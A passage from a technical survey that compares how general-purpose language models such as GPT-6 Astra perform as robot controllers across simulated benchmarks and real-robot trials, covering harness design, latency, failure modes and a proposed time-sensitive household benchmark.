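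The real videos showed only billiards, bouncing balls and toy cars, which a simulator handles well. A sink full of greasy dishes would be much harder to reconstruct.

All these results come from answering questions, and no robot acted on the answers. To use the method, a robot would have to build its simulation from partial views, finish before the scene changed, and keep revising the simulation afterward. Zeng and colleagues' agent can't change its basic model of the scene once it starts experimenting. That is reasonable for a finished video, but a robot learns something new about friction or weight every time it touches an object.

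### Generalist's objection to the labels

Generalist rejects the choice between VLAs and world models. The company says it has combined ideas from both for more than a year. It argues that developers should pick a goal, such as 99% success after an hour of robot data, and use whatever methods reach it. In its view, starting from a vision-language model or pretraining on ordinary video is a "crutch" for companies with too little robot data.

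Generalist is right that the categories overlap. π0.7 is a VLA that can use images from a world model, and DreamZero learns its movements by flow matching, as π0 does. But developers who drop the labels still need to know which components help, and Generalist gives no comparison of GEN-1 with and without prediction.

Its point about data may be more important. DreamZero's largest leads came after training on about 500 hours of robot recordings, and they mostly disappeared on tasks with plenty of demonstrations. Generalist has about a thousand times as much data on physical interaction. If video prediction mainly makes up for missing experience, it could help a small laboratory a lot but add little to a model like GEN-1.

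## How well do general-purpose models control robots in simulation?

GPT-6 Astra completes nearly all of its attempts at short tabletop tasks if it has studied demonstrations first. It completes about a third of long household activities, and it does badly when it has to control fingers or legs continuously. Its scores depend heavily on how many steps a test allows and how much of the work the harness does.

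### From image to movement

A general-purpose model outputs text, so the harness has to turn that text into motor commands and report back what happened. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected four models to the simulated robots of RoboColiseum, the platform from the pot example, with a harness called Agent2Act. Each turn goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the instruction, the current camera images, the measured positions of the joints and gripper, and a short record of what the model has already tried. Standing notes describe the robot, including the shape of its gripper and the positions of its cameras.
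2. The model can ask for depth readings, which contain simulated noise.
3. The model writes down what it is trying to do, one or more target positions for the gripper, whether to open or close it, and what it expects to see afterwards.
4. The harness checks whether the arm can reach each target. It carries out the highest-ranked target that passes, or tells the model why none did.
5. The model receives new images and a comparison of the requested and actual movements. It then continues, corrects itself or declares the task finished. The simulator decides separately whether the task has succeeded.

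In the RoboDojo tests in the October study *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a command gives each arm three coordinates in metres for the gripper's target position, four numbers for its orientation, and "open" or "close". The target can be at most 5 cm from the gripper's current position, so moving the gripper 30 cm takes at least six commands, with new images after each one.

Ordinary software then works out how the joints must turn, a calculation known as inverse kinematics. The Galbot Team (2026), in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, used a standard method called damped least squares. In its basic form, the method repeats this step until the gripper is close enough to the target:

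Δq = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λ²I)⁻¹e

- e is the gap between the gripper's current pose and the target, in distance and rotation.
- J is a matrix that describes how the gripper moves when each joint turns slightly.
- Δq is the resulting change in the joint angles.
- λ is a small damping constant, and I is the identity matrix.

When an arm is almost straight, shifting its gripper slightly in certain directions might require enormous joint movements. The damping limits these movements but makes the gripper's motion less exact.

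In the October study, Astra also wrote Python programs that looked up a demonstrated movement and adapted it to the current scene.

### Twelve benchmarks

The October study tested Astra on 12 existing benchmarks. Where a benchmark came with training demonstrations, Astra studied them before the test and prepared a package of notes, sample movements, reference images, programs and recovery procedures. For most RoboDojo tasks, it studied ten demonstrations. The researchers then froze the package, and each attempt started in a fresh session with no memory of the others.

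Astra adapted the demonstrations instead of replaying them. In one task, loading a ball into a box with two hands, it supported the ball as demonstrated but adjusted for a 4 to 5 cm difference in the height of the work surface.

The table compares Astra's success rates with the best published results for robot-trained systems as of October 12.

| Benchmark | What the robot does | Best robot-trained system | Astra, standard steps | Astra, up to 10 times the steps |
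|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++ | Short chains of tabletop chores | 82.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| LIBERO-PRO | Tabletop tasks with altered scenes | 50.0% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | Long chains of tabletop chores | 44.0% | 82.2% | 98.9% |
| SIMPLE | Humanoid picking and carrying | 92.5% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| DexJoCo | Tool use with robot hands | 40.3% | 78.2% | 87.3% |
| RoboLab | Tabletop tasks, no demonstrations | 42.9% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
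| RoboDojo | Two-armed manipulation | 29.6% | 27.6% | 81.9% |
| Bench2Dex | Two-handed manipulation | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
| VLN-CE R2R | Following a route | 77.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% |
| VLN-CE RxR | Following a more detailed route | 76.5% | 82.0% | 90.0% |
| BEHAVIOR | Whole household activities | 14.8% | 37.0% | Not tested |
| LHPR-VLN | Reaching several places in order | 2.4% | 21.1% | 28.9% |

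The LIBERO results are the most impressive, but they don't all test the same abilities. On Long++ and Ultra-Long, the harness gave Astra the objects' positions and the next skill to use. On LIBERO-PRO, Astra had to locate the objects from camera images, and it still succeeded in 786 of 800 attempts at the standard budget. Access to exact positions therefore can't be the only reason for the high scores.

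On RoboDojo and Bench2Dex, Astra matched the best robot-trained policies at the standard step limit and beat them only when allowed extra steps. When it could continue, it succeeded in about three-quarters of the RoboDojo attempts left unfinished at the standard limit. The gain was largest on precision tasks such as inserting a key or plugging in a charger, where success rose from 15% to 87.5%. With extra steps, Astra can look again and adjust if a plug misses the socket.

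But the last column isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the robot-trained policies had only the standard number of steps. Some might have done better with more, although a policy that can't recognize its mistakes might repeat them. Extra attempts also have little downside in simulation, where the world can be paused while the model computes. The standard RoboDojo budgets allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing during these pauses. With the larger budget, an attempt took an average of 3.6 hours of computing and about 39 million tokens, which cost roughly $39 by the researchers' rule of thumb.

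RoboDojo also shows how much performance depends on having demonstrations of the task itself. Eight of its 42 tasks have none, so Astra used a package based on the other 34. With the extra steps, it succeeded in 67.5% of attempts at these eight tasks, the lowest rate of any group. At the standard budget, it succeeded in 15%, compared with 31% in an earlier test of Astra by RoboDojo's developers, who didn't use these packages. But on memory tasks, it scored 70% with the packages and 39% in the earlier test. Demonstrations of other tasks may not help and could even hurt performance, though the two tests used different harnesses and the 15% comes from only 40 attempts.

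Long tasks remained hard. On BEHAVIOR, Astra more than doubled the previous best score but still failed at 63% of the activities. On LHPR-VLN, with an extended budget, it reached 63% of the individual places but completed only 29% of the routes, which have two to four places each. This is close to the 25% expected for a route with three independent stages, each with a 63% chance of success. The 29% may overstate Astra's ability, because the researchers left out 91 of the 205 routes in which a target wasn't visible along the reference path. They also gave the extended budget only to routes that had failed and kept the better result, so some of the gain from the extended budget may come from having a second chance.

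Many of the remaining failures began when Astra misjudged what it had already done. It judged that a mug was hanging on its peg because the handle and peg overlapped in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table. In a jigsaw task, it reported that the four pieces formed a rectangle, but the simulator hadn't ended the attempt, so it kept adjusting the pieces and pulled them apart. In another attempt, after putting away a laptop and hanging up a pair of headphones, it went back to straighten one earcup and pulled the headphones off their stand.

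### Correcting a faster policy

In September, the Galbot Team tested whether Astra, a general-purpose model, controls a robot better alone or when supervising π0.5, a robot-trained policy. π0.5 proposes 50 movements at a time. Astra either lets the robot carry out the first 1 to 15 of them or replaces the proposal with up to five movements of its own.

The table shows success rates on ten RoboDojo tasks, ten RoboLab tasks and 15 tasks from RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks for an arm on a moving base. Each RoboDojo and RoboLab row covers 50 attempts per method, and each RoboCasa365 row covers 25. π0.5's RoboDojo figure instead comes from published results adjusted to the same mix of tasks.

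| Tasks | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, with π0.5 fine-tuned on the tasks | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, new to π0.5 | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboCasa365, single skills π0.5 had practised | 52% | 28% | 52% |
| RoboCasa365, longer tasks π0.5 had practised | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| RoboCasa365, longer tasks new to π0.5 | 4% | 56% | 36% |

Having Astra supervise π0.5 helped on tasks π0.5 had been trained on, but not on tasks that were new to it. This is probably because π0.5's proposals are often worth keeping on familiar tasks, while on new ones Astra has to correct many bad proposals. The difference on RoboLab is only three attempts and could easily be chance, but the last row of the table shows a difference in the same direction.

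The effect of adding π0.5 also varied widely between tasks. On RoboDojo, it raised Astra's success rate from 20% to 100% at putting bottles in a bin, and from 40% to 100% at folding clothes. But it lowered the rate from 100% to 60% at classifying objects, where the main difficulty is choosing what goes where.

On RoboDojo, π0.5 supplied 86% of the movements in the combined system, but token use fell by only 45% because Astra still had to review the π0.5 proposals it accepted.

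The Galbot Team's 98% on RoboLab is much higher than the 57.1% in the October study, although both studies tested Astra without demonstrations. The Galbot Team used ten of the benchmark's 120 tasks, mostly picking up an object and placing it somewhere. They also allowed Astra repeat attempts and, in two cases, gave it 500 decisions instead of the usual 180. The 57.1% is therefore the better guide to Astra's performance on RoboLab as a whole.

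Astra did far worse when it had to coordinate many joints continuously. In one test, a robot hand already held a cylinder and had to keep turning it. Astra kept the cylinder within the allowed distance of its target angle 0.5% of the time, compared with 77% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning for this task alone. With a rectangular block, Astra never lost its grip but turned the block too slowly. To keep an object turning, some fingers have to let go and move while the others hold on, and Astra mostly kept the grip it had. The DexJoCo tasks are easier in this respect because many of them, such as hammering a nail or watering a plant, mainly require the hand to hold a tool while the arm moves.

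Walking was just as difficult when Astra had to specify the whole movement. For each half-second, it wrote 1,625 numbers covering the position and speed of every joint in a humanoid, and a separate controller tried to follow them. Astra made five attempts at one obstacle course, carrying notes from each attempt to the next, but the robot never reached the goal. A specialized motion generator got the same robot there in 13 seconds. When Astra chose only things like speed and direction, and pretrained controllers produced the movements, it outscored three reinforcement-learning methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks.

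### Practising without a teacher

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, a test in which each model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, the model learns from five practice attempts in different scenes and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It then makes ten scored attempts, each in a new scene with a different room, layout and task details.

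GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer version OpenAI released in November, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, the three models scored 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7, respectively.

Four tasks accounted for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in all ten attempts at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. It also walked the robot to its goal in all ten navigation attempts, as did every other model. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks: making a chess move, putting a box on a shelf, pouring water through a coffee dripper, watering plants, loading a dishwasher and loading a washing machine.

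Every model failed nearly every attempt at the last two tasks. The dishwasher task involves a single dish, and the models got it into the rack in only five of 90 attempts in total. No model finished an attempt at the laundry task with any laundry in the washing machine. In the humanoid trials described earlier, a policy trained on 100 demonstrations got a plate into a real rack in seven of ten attempts, although that robot didn't have to walk. For loading a dishwasher, a small amount of the right robot data may help more than a much more capable model.

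### Four models on RoboColiseum

Yin and colleagues divided RoboColiseum into eight tracks, each testing a different ability. Huang and colleagues ran four general-purpose models on four of these tracks, without demonstrations and with one attempt per case. The table compares these models with the two highest-scoring robot-trained policies. All scores are out of 100 and include partial credit.

| System | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation | Robustness | Average |
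|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon (robot-trained) | 90 | 68 | 66 | 87 | 78 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied (robot-trained) | 89 | 74 | 64 | 80 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 83 | 47 | 79 | 76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99 | 78 | 46 | 80 | 76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96 | 78 | 40 | 70 | 71 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 86 | 69 | 39 | 73 | 67 |

The top systems have almost equal average scores, but their strengths differ. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are better at working out which object to move and where to put it, while the robot-trained policies are better at handling objects. The manipulation track includes pouring, scooping and opening a door.

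A pair of tasks from the spatial track separates the two abilities. The four general-purpose models scored between 67 and 100 at stacking blocks, but all scored zero at stacking bowls. Both tasks involve nearly the same spatial relation, but the bowls were harder because the robot had to grip a thin rim, and it kept failing until it ran out of steps.

Huang and colleagues attribute most failures in general manipulation to a poor understanding of how to handle particular objects, as with the pot. Precise alignment was also a problem. In separate trials, Astra fitted a round block into its hole but couldn't line up an Ethernet cable with its port or a phone with its charger. When it missed a slot with a coin, the coin landed flat on the lid and the robot couldn't pick it up.

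The robustness track changes conditions such as lighting, camera position and image quality. When some images were missing, noisy or taken through a partly covered lens, GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 96 with clean images to 18, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 97 to 76.

### What the harness contributes

The October study also measured how much Astra's RoboDojo score depends on the harness. All results below use the same model and the standard number of steps.

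| How Astra controls the robot | Success | Tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|
| One gripper position per decision (baseline) | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| A direction and distance instead of a position | 18.1% | 1.9 |
| Joint angles instead of a gripper position | 9.7% | 1.1 |
| Always four positions per decision | 11.4% | 0.4 |
| One to four positions, as Astra chooses | 20.0% | 1.1 |
| Sets subgoals for π0.5 without reviewing its movements | 5.8% | 0.4 |
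| Reviews π0.5's movements one at a time | 23.6% | 7.7 |
| Reviews π0.5's movements four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Controls the robot alone after studying demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| Studies demonstrations and reviews π0.5's movements | 54.2% | 19.3 |

Joint angles are harder for the model because moving the gripper in a straight line usually requires turning several joints by different amounts at once. Inverse kinematics calculates those amounts exactly, so it makes little sense to have a language model do it. On RoboColiseum's simpler tasks, however, Astra completed eight of ten with joint angles and nine of ten with gripper positions.

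The results for action chunks suggest that the model should decide how often to look. When Astra always issued four positions at once, it used far fewer tokens but succeeded less often. When it could choose between one and four, it did better than the baseline and still used less than half as many tokens. It could move further between looks in open space and look more often near an object.

π0.5 succeeded in 6.9% of attempts on its own. Having Astra set its subgoals didn't improve on that, so telling the policy what to do next evidently wasn't enough. The improvement came when Astra could inspect each proposed movement and change it before the robot moved. Studying demonstrations and reviewing π0.5's movements also worked much better together than the separate gains would suggest. Demonstrations added 14 percentage points to the baseline and π0.5 added up to 10, but the two together added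 39.

Huang and colleagues removed information from their harness to test which information the model needs. With all of it, Astra completed nine of ten simple picking tasks in an average of 17 decisions. Without the comparison of requested and actual movements, it completed eight but needed 36 decisions. Without depth readings, it completed eight and needed 21. Removing the description of the gripper hurt performance most, with Astra completing seven tasks and needing 52 decisions. It tended to keep the same gripper orientation when a grasp failed.

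Each task ran only once per condition, so completing one or two fewer tasks could be due to chance. The increase in decisions is more informative, since the number more than doubled in two of these three tests. This suggests that Astra can often make up for missing information by trial and error, which is slow and works only when mistakes are harmless.

Memory was harder to replace. With a record of its earlier actions, Astra put a block in a box in all four layouts that Huang and colleagues tried. Without the record, it succeeded in two. In the other two, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempts to place it.

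### Why the scores differ so much

In WorldLeague, by contrast, the best system, Fable 5.2, scored only 28.58 out of 100, even with partial credit. The table compares the share of goals fully achieved in WorldLeague with success rates from other tests of the same models or a newer version.

| Test | Preparation | How the model gives commands | Robot | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | Notes from earlier practice runs | Gripper movements | One fixed arm | GPT-6 Astra 98% |
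| RoboDojo, October study | Demonstrations of most tasks | Gripper positions, often from its own programs | Two fixed arms | GPT-6 Astra 28%, or 82% with extra steps |
| RoboDojo, baseline harness | None | One gripper position at a time | Two fixed arms | GPT-6 Astra 16% |
| AA-Robotics-Sim | Five practice attempts per task | Its own code | Humanoid | Fable 5.2 43%, GPT-6.2 Astra 61% |
| WorldLeague | None | One command at a time from a fixed list | Two arms on a moving base | Fable 5.2 22%, GPT-6 Astra 13% |

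Demonstrations and extra steps seem to explain much of the difference between Astra's scores on RoboDojo and WorldLeague. Without either, its RoboDojo score falls from 82% to 16%, close to its 13% in WorldLeague. More steps would probably help in WorldLeague too, since Astra usually ran out of decisions there, but they might help less than on RoboDojo. They helped only modestly on the long routes of LHPR-VLN, where Astra could lose track of its plan and wander.

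Practice and code may matter as well. Fable scored 57.5 with partial credit in AA-Robotics-Sim, about twice its WorldLeague score. In AA-Robotics-Sim it could practise and write programs, which it couldn't do in WorldLeague. The tasks also differed, so we can't tell how much practice or code contributed.

WorldLeague's command format is probably not a major handicap. Many of its commands give a direction and a distance, and Astra did slightly better on RoboDojo with such commands than with exact positions. Models may be restricted more by being unable to combine commands into a program, but none of these studies tested that separately.

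The type of task matters even when the model has demonstrations. In LIBERO, the arm stands in front of a table with everything within reach. A WorldLeague robot often has to drive to the right spot before it can grasp anything, and Sol often got this wrong and tried to grasp objects that were out of reach. The closest match to WorldLeague in the October study is BEHAVIOR, where Astra succeeded 37% of the time with demonstrations and a generous number of steps. In RoboCasa365, which also uses a moving base, Astra succeeded 33% of the time without demonstrations. These scores are much closer to the WorldLeague results than to the LIBERO results.

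A score with demonstrations is a reasonable guide for a robot that will repeat a known job, but scores without them matter more for a generalist. Not all of those scores are low. Astra scored 57.1% on RoboLab without demonstrations, well above the 46.2% that Runway later reported for Praxis-1. General-purpose models can therefore do many unfamiliar tabletop tasks without being shown how.

The October study also tested Astra in a simulated apartment under conditions closer to WorldLeague's, with no demonstrations and a world that kept running while the model computed. It reports examples of failures instead of a success rate. Astra opened the refrigerator to put away some milk, turned to carrying fruit, and left the door open for almost eight minutes. It kept pushing an unfamiliar tap handle that had to be turned, until the sink overflowed. While frying an egg, it correctly decided to turn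 off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner went off about 90 seconds too late and the egg charred.

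## What changes on real robots, where time and mistakes cost?

On real robots, GPT-6 Astra can pick up, stack and sort solid objects without demonstrations, but it needs many minutes for jobs that take a person seconds. It also failed in all 11 attempts to push a plug into a socket. In simulation, the same model plugged in a charger in all five attempts, after studying demonstrations and with up to ten times the usual number of steps. On a real robot, there are often no demonstrations to study, and extra steps take more time.

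### Eight robots

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* includes trials on eight robots, from single arms to a humanoid. Astra received no demonstrations, but on most of the robots people gave it written information such as joint limits, camera positions and safety rules, and sometimes advice on where to grip. The usual limit was an hour of real time rather than a number of steps. An operator held an emergency stop, and a person judged the physical result, regardless of what the model reported.

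| Robot | Successes out of attempts |
|---|---|
| Franka 3, one arm | Stacking blocks 6/6, folding a garment 2/4, inserting a plug 0/3 |
| Franka Panda, one arm | Stacking tape rolls 3/3, folding a towel 2/2, folding a cloth 1/2, inserting a plug 0/5 |
| AgileX PiPER, one arm | Nesting containers 3/3, folding clothes 3/3, inserting a plug 0/3 |
| AgileX Piper, two arms | 12 tabletop tasks 14/14 |
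| Tianji M6S, two arms with multi-fingered hands | Grasping a toy 3/3 and a bottle 1/3 with scripts written by people, grasping a toy with Astra's own code 0/3 |
| Galaxea R1 Pro, two arms on wheels | Six tabletop tasks 9/9, finding a washing machine and pressing a button 2/2, collecting flowers 0/2 |
| AgileX Tracer, a wheeled base with an arm | Finding its way to places, objects and people 9/23 |
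| Unitree G1, a humanoid | Picking up a toy and dropping it 2/3, walking to a table 3/3 |

The reported total for rigid pick-and-place is 17 successes in 18 attempts. This total seems to include the blocks, the tape rolls, the containers and the two toy tasks, but not the bottle or the attempts with Astra's own grasping code. Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at stacking or nesting on single arms with two-fingered grippers, but in six of 12 attempts at grasping with multi-fingered hands.

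The perfect scores in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover only one or two runs per task and leave out any runs the researchers didn't report. The researchers present these two-armed Piper runs as demonstrations of what Astra can do, and the runs do show a wide range of abilities. Astra built a pyramid from six towel rolls, folded a T-shirt in eight minutes, and held a milk carton between two arms with no software to coordinate the arms.

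Cloth was harder to handle, and the results are difficult to judge because the operators had no common standard for success. Astra succeeded in eight of 11 folding attempts on the single arms, but on the PiPER arm, a smaller, layered packet of cloth counted as a success even with wrinkles and uneven edges. One successful fold on the Panda arm took 196 minutes.

Apart from the plugs, tasks that involved moving around a room went worst. The Tracer's poor sensors explain some of its failures, since Astra had only a camera image and could not measure how far the robot had moved or detect collisions. But Astra also lost track of its progress, and in some runs it forgot that the robot had already reached the goal area. When told to pass a chair on the left, it kept confirming which side the chair was on and sometimes lost its way.

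Results also depended on what the cameras could see. When a single arm held a flower from above, its wrist camera couldn't see the mouth of the vase, and the flower ended up beside the vase. With two arms, Astra moved the free one until its camera showed the opening, then inserted the flower. Policies trained on demonstrations have little chance to learn this, because people who steer robots by remote control usually watch from where they stand and so rarely move a robot's camera to get a better view.

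### Eleven plugs

The plug attempts failed for different reasons on the three arms. On the Franka 3, the first push typically hit the socket, and the robot's safety system stopped the motion. On the Panda, Astra gripped the plug without checking whether that grip would allow an insertion. In one attempt, it made 117 tool calls, detected that each small push moved the arm less than the last, backed off by 2.2 mm and reported that it couldn't confirm the insertion. That attempt cost about $11 at the researchers' rule of thumb of one dollar per million tokens.

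On the PiPER arm, the cameras showed the pins and the socket poorly, and the arm couldn't easily reach positions that would have given a better view. Two of the three attempts with this arm ended when it reported a collision fault.

Eleven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28%, so they don't prove that Astra can never do this task. But other results also suggest that it struggles with this kind of task. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests with a real arm in which Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. Both tasks require the robot to find an object, grip it and carry it to a target, but the puzzle piece also has to line up with the slot, while the block can land anywhere in the bowl.

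### Trials by other testers

XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, runs a larger test called Ember-0. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), another Chinese news report, describes its 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot, each run 30 times. Six identical stations working in parallel can finish all 480 runs in a day. People then label the sub-steps, failed grasps and collisions.

GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 19.6%, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%. Each score is based on 480 runs, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The newer model was the first to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt task, which suggests that their average success rate on it was below about 3%. Other tasks include pulling a towel to bring a distant soft toy closer and tilting a tray so that a ball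 rolls into a bowl.

XDOF expects models to saturate Ember-0 soon, but even GPT-6.2 Astra still fails nearly three in five attempts. Playground reported in November that most real-robot tasks were still unsolved. GPT-6 Astra's 19.6% is probably a better guide to its ability on real arms than its perfect record on the two-armed Piper, because XDOF fixed the number of runs in advance and counted the failures.

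Toloka, a data company, compared ways of giving Astra control of a real two-armed robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that when Astra steered the robot using camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a difficult object-selection test, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. Each attempt with camera images cost about $5. When Astra instead had to choose ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier version of the test. Ready-made movements therefore don't always help, at least when the model has to choose them from text.

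Artificial Analysis also started with physical arms in its own lab, in an October preview called AA-Robotics v0.1, before it built its simulated humanoid test.

### Why another attempt is not free

A simulated robot can miss a socket 20 times without damaging anything, but a real one can damage itself, the object or its surroundings. Its controller therefore stops it when a contact exceeds a limit. These stops usually ended the trial. Folding thin cloth also triggered them, because the gripper easily touched the table. Astra couldn't recover from hardware faults, and on the Panda it declared the task failed.

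Motors also heat up. The finger joints on one of the Tianji robot's hands stalled under load during repeated attempts to grasp an object. Astra could not measure the load directly, and the only safeguard was a temperature limit it had set for itself, which the hand reached at 62°C. On the Galaxea robot, an overheated torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers, with one of the eight flowers in the basket.

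Other mistakes can't be undone. In its failed attempt with the toy, the G1 humanoid dropped it off the table. The researchers had locked the robot's waist and legs for this task, so it couldn't reach down to pick up the toy.

A small calculation shows how much such risks reduce the value of trying again. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, and that a failed try ends the whole attempt with probability h, through a fault, a breakage or a lost object. The chance of success within n tries is then:

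P(n) = p × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q), where q = (1 − p)(1 − h)

Here q is the chance that a try fails but leaves the robot able to continue. The table assumes the robot succeeds on 20% of tries.

| Failed tries that end the attempt | 1 try | 4 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% | 89% |
| One in ten | 20% | 52% | 69% |
| Half | 20% | 32% | 33% |

The first row resembles a simulation in which failures do no harm, and ten tries turn a poor success rate into a good one. In the last row, all the tries after the fourth combined add only one percentage point. That row is plausible, since two of the three failed insertions on the PiPER arm ended in a fault. If each try takes 15 minutes, a one-hour limit allows only four, which cuts the best case from 89% to 59%.

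The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success. A model that learns from its failures would do better than the formula predicts, and one that repeats the same bad grip would do worse.

Extra steps take time and money even in simulation. Astra filled a pen holder on RoboDojo in all five attempts, but averaged 263 minutes and 55 million tokens, or about $55, per attempt. On the real two-armed Piper, Astra put pens into a holder twice, in 11 and 14 minutes. The simulated version limited each command to 5 cm of movement and the two set-ups differed in other ways, so the shorter times don't show that the real world is easier.

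### A 40-second decision at a conveyor

A real conveyor keeps moving while the model computes. Suppose that it carries an object at 10 cm per second and that a model needs 40 seconds to turn a camera image into a command. By the time the arm starts to move, the object has travelled:

10 cm/s × 40 s = 400 cm

Suppose a robot has to pick an object off a conveyor belt moving at 10 cm per second, and its gripper can tolerate an error of 2 cm. A model that aims at the object's last seen position has to act within 0.2 seconds. If it takes 40 seconds, the gripper closes on empty belt four metres behind the object.

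The model could instead aim at where the object will be. But a 1% error in its estimate of the belt's speed would put the gripper 4 cm off, so the estimate would have to be accurate to within half a percent. The model would also have to predict how long its decision will take, because if the answer arrives after 45 seconds instead of 40, the object will be another half a metre down the belt.

Forty seconds is long but plausible, since the median request to Astra on the G1 took about 25 seconds. The object would move 2.5 metres in that time.

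A fast controller solves most of this problem. The model selects an object while it is still far upstream and sends that selection to the controller, which then tracks the object with its own camera. The controller updates 50 times a second, so the object moves only 2 mm between updates. A robot-trained policy that replans every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds would have to allow for 3 to 5 cm of movement.

The controller doesn't make the model's decisions faster, though. If every object needs its own decision, a single copy of the model can handle only 90 objects an hour, spaced four metres apart on average. Running several copies at once would raise that number, but each object would still have to come into view at least 40 seconds before it reached the arm. The model could also give the controller a rule, such as "pick up every cracked cup". The model would then need to decide only once, but the controller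 would have to recognize cracks by itself.

### What a fast controller can and cannot fix

Balance is the clearest case where a fast controller is necessary. 机器之心 reports that when Astra tried to make a four-legged robot walk with 50 direct commands a second, the run lasted only five seconds because the model couldn't respond quickly enough. Berman and colleagues had already found that models were much too slow for this kind of control.

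On the real G1, the manufacturer's controller handled the legs, and Astra chose only when to turn, walk and stop. The robot walked at 15 cm per second. If it had kept walking during a typical 25-second wait for the model, it would have covered 3.7 metres. Each command therefore lasted at most 1.5 seconds, enough to walk about 22 cm, and then the robot stood still until the next one. In one run, Astra shortened its commands from 0.8 to 0.15 seconds as the robot approached a table. All three runs ended without a collision, but each took 8 to 13 minutes.

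A controller can also make contact safer. Astra fully inserted a connector in 136 of 150 real trials when it used the software described earlier, which checks the force before each small movement. In the October study's trials on real robots, Astra never inserted a plug. The connectors, robots and instructions also differed, so the software can't explain the whole difference, but the results suggest that Astra's trouble with plugs comes largely from how it controls contact.

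Delegation can also reduce how often the robot has to wait for the large model. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) summarizes a three-layer system tested on RoboMME, a benchmark of manipulation tasks that require memory. Astra chooses a subgoal, such as finding an object that has gone out of sight. π0.5 carries out the movements, and a small vision-language model checks after each stretch of movement whether the robot has reached the subgoal. An attempt needed an average of 3.6 calls to Astra and took 81 seconds. The system succeeded 79% of the time, almost 35 percentage points above the best published result without privileged information.

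Setting subgoals for π0.5 didn't help on RoboDojo, where nothing checked whether the robot had reached them. The arrangement may work because of the small monitor, although the tasks also differed.

A fast controller can't make up for a bad plan. If the model grips a plug in a way that makes insertion impossible, force control only makes the failure gentler. The robot also needs a controller that works for its particular body. On the Tianji robot, Astra failed to lift the toy in all three hour-long attempts when it used its own grasping code. With scripts written by human experts, it succeeded in all three attempts, the fastest taking nine minutes.

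Some failures involve both speed and planning. The Galaxea robot found a washing machine and pressed its "Warm" button in both attempts, which counted as success, but the machine never started. "Start" has to be pressed soon after "Warm", and in one run the machine also showed a fault code. The researchers attribute the failure to the machine, but people use appliances like this every day, and a robot that pauses between button presses may not be able to. A controller could press both buttons quickly, but only if the model had planned the two presses together in advance.

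Faster models would also help a great deal. The two successful attempts to pick up the toy with the G1 took 75 and 88 minutes, and waiting for Astra took up about 90% of that time. If the model had answered instantly, the same actions would have taken roughly six to ten minutes. That is still slow for picking up a soft toy, though part of the remaining time went to capturing images.

### A benchmark with a running clock

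Most benchmarks hide these costs, so the researchers behind the October study built a prototype of a different kind. It follows three principles:

- Tasks come from what people need, in the words a person would use, such as "Could you make me breakfast?"
- The robot gets no demonstrations and has to find out for itself how the home and its appliances work.
- The world keeps changing while the model computes.

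The prototype is a simulation of a two-armed robot in a one-bedroom apartment. The burnt egg and the open refrigerator described in the previous section happened in this simulation, not on a real robot.

The scoring differs from that of existing tests. In BEHAVIOR's bacon-cooking activity, an attempt succeeds as soon as the bacon counts as cooked and the refrigerator is open. The robot doesn't have to turn off the stove. Burnt bacon also passes, because "cooked" means only that the food once got hot enough.

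For breakfast, the researchers sketch a score that depends on what the robot serves and when. Toast is worth 0.5, toast with egg 0.8, and toast with egg and coffee 1.0. The resident leaves in 15 minutes, so the meal keeps its full value until then and loses it steadily over the next 15 minutes. If the judge multiplies the two parts, the score for a meal of worth w served after t minutes is:

- w, if t is at most 15;
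- w × (30 − t) / 15, if t is between 15 and 30;
- 0, if t is above 30.

Egg on toast after ten minutes scores 0.8, while the full breakfast after 25 minutes scores 0.33. A robot as slow as the G1 was with its toy would score zero for any meal.

The judge would also enforce duties that the request doesn't mention. In the researchers' example, the robot has to close the refrigerator within a minute of opening it, turn off an empty burner within two minutes and dry a wet floor within five. The judge continues monitoring for five minutes after the robot reports that it has finished. A check of the final state would have missed that Astra left the refrigerator open, because the door was closed by the end.

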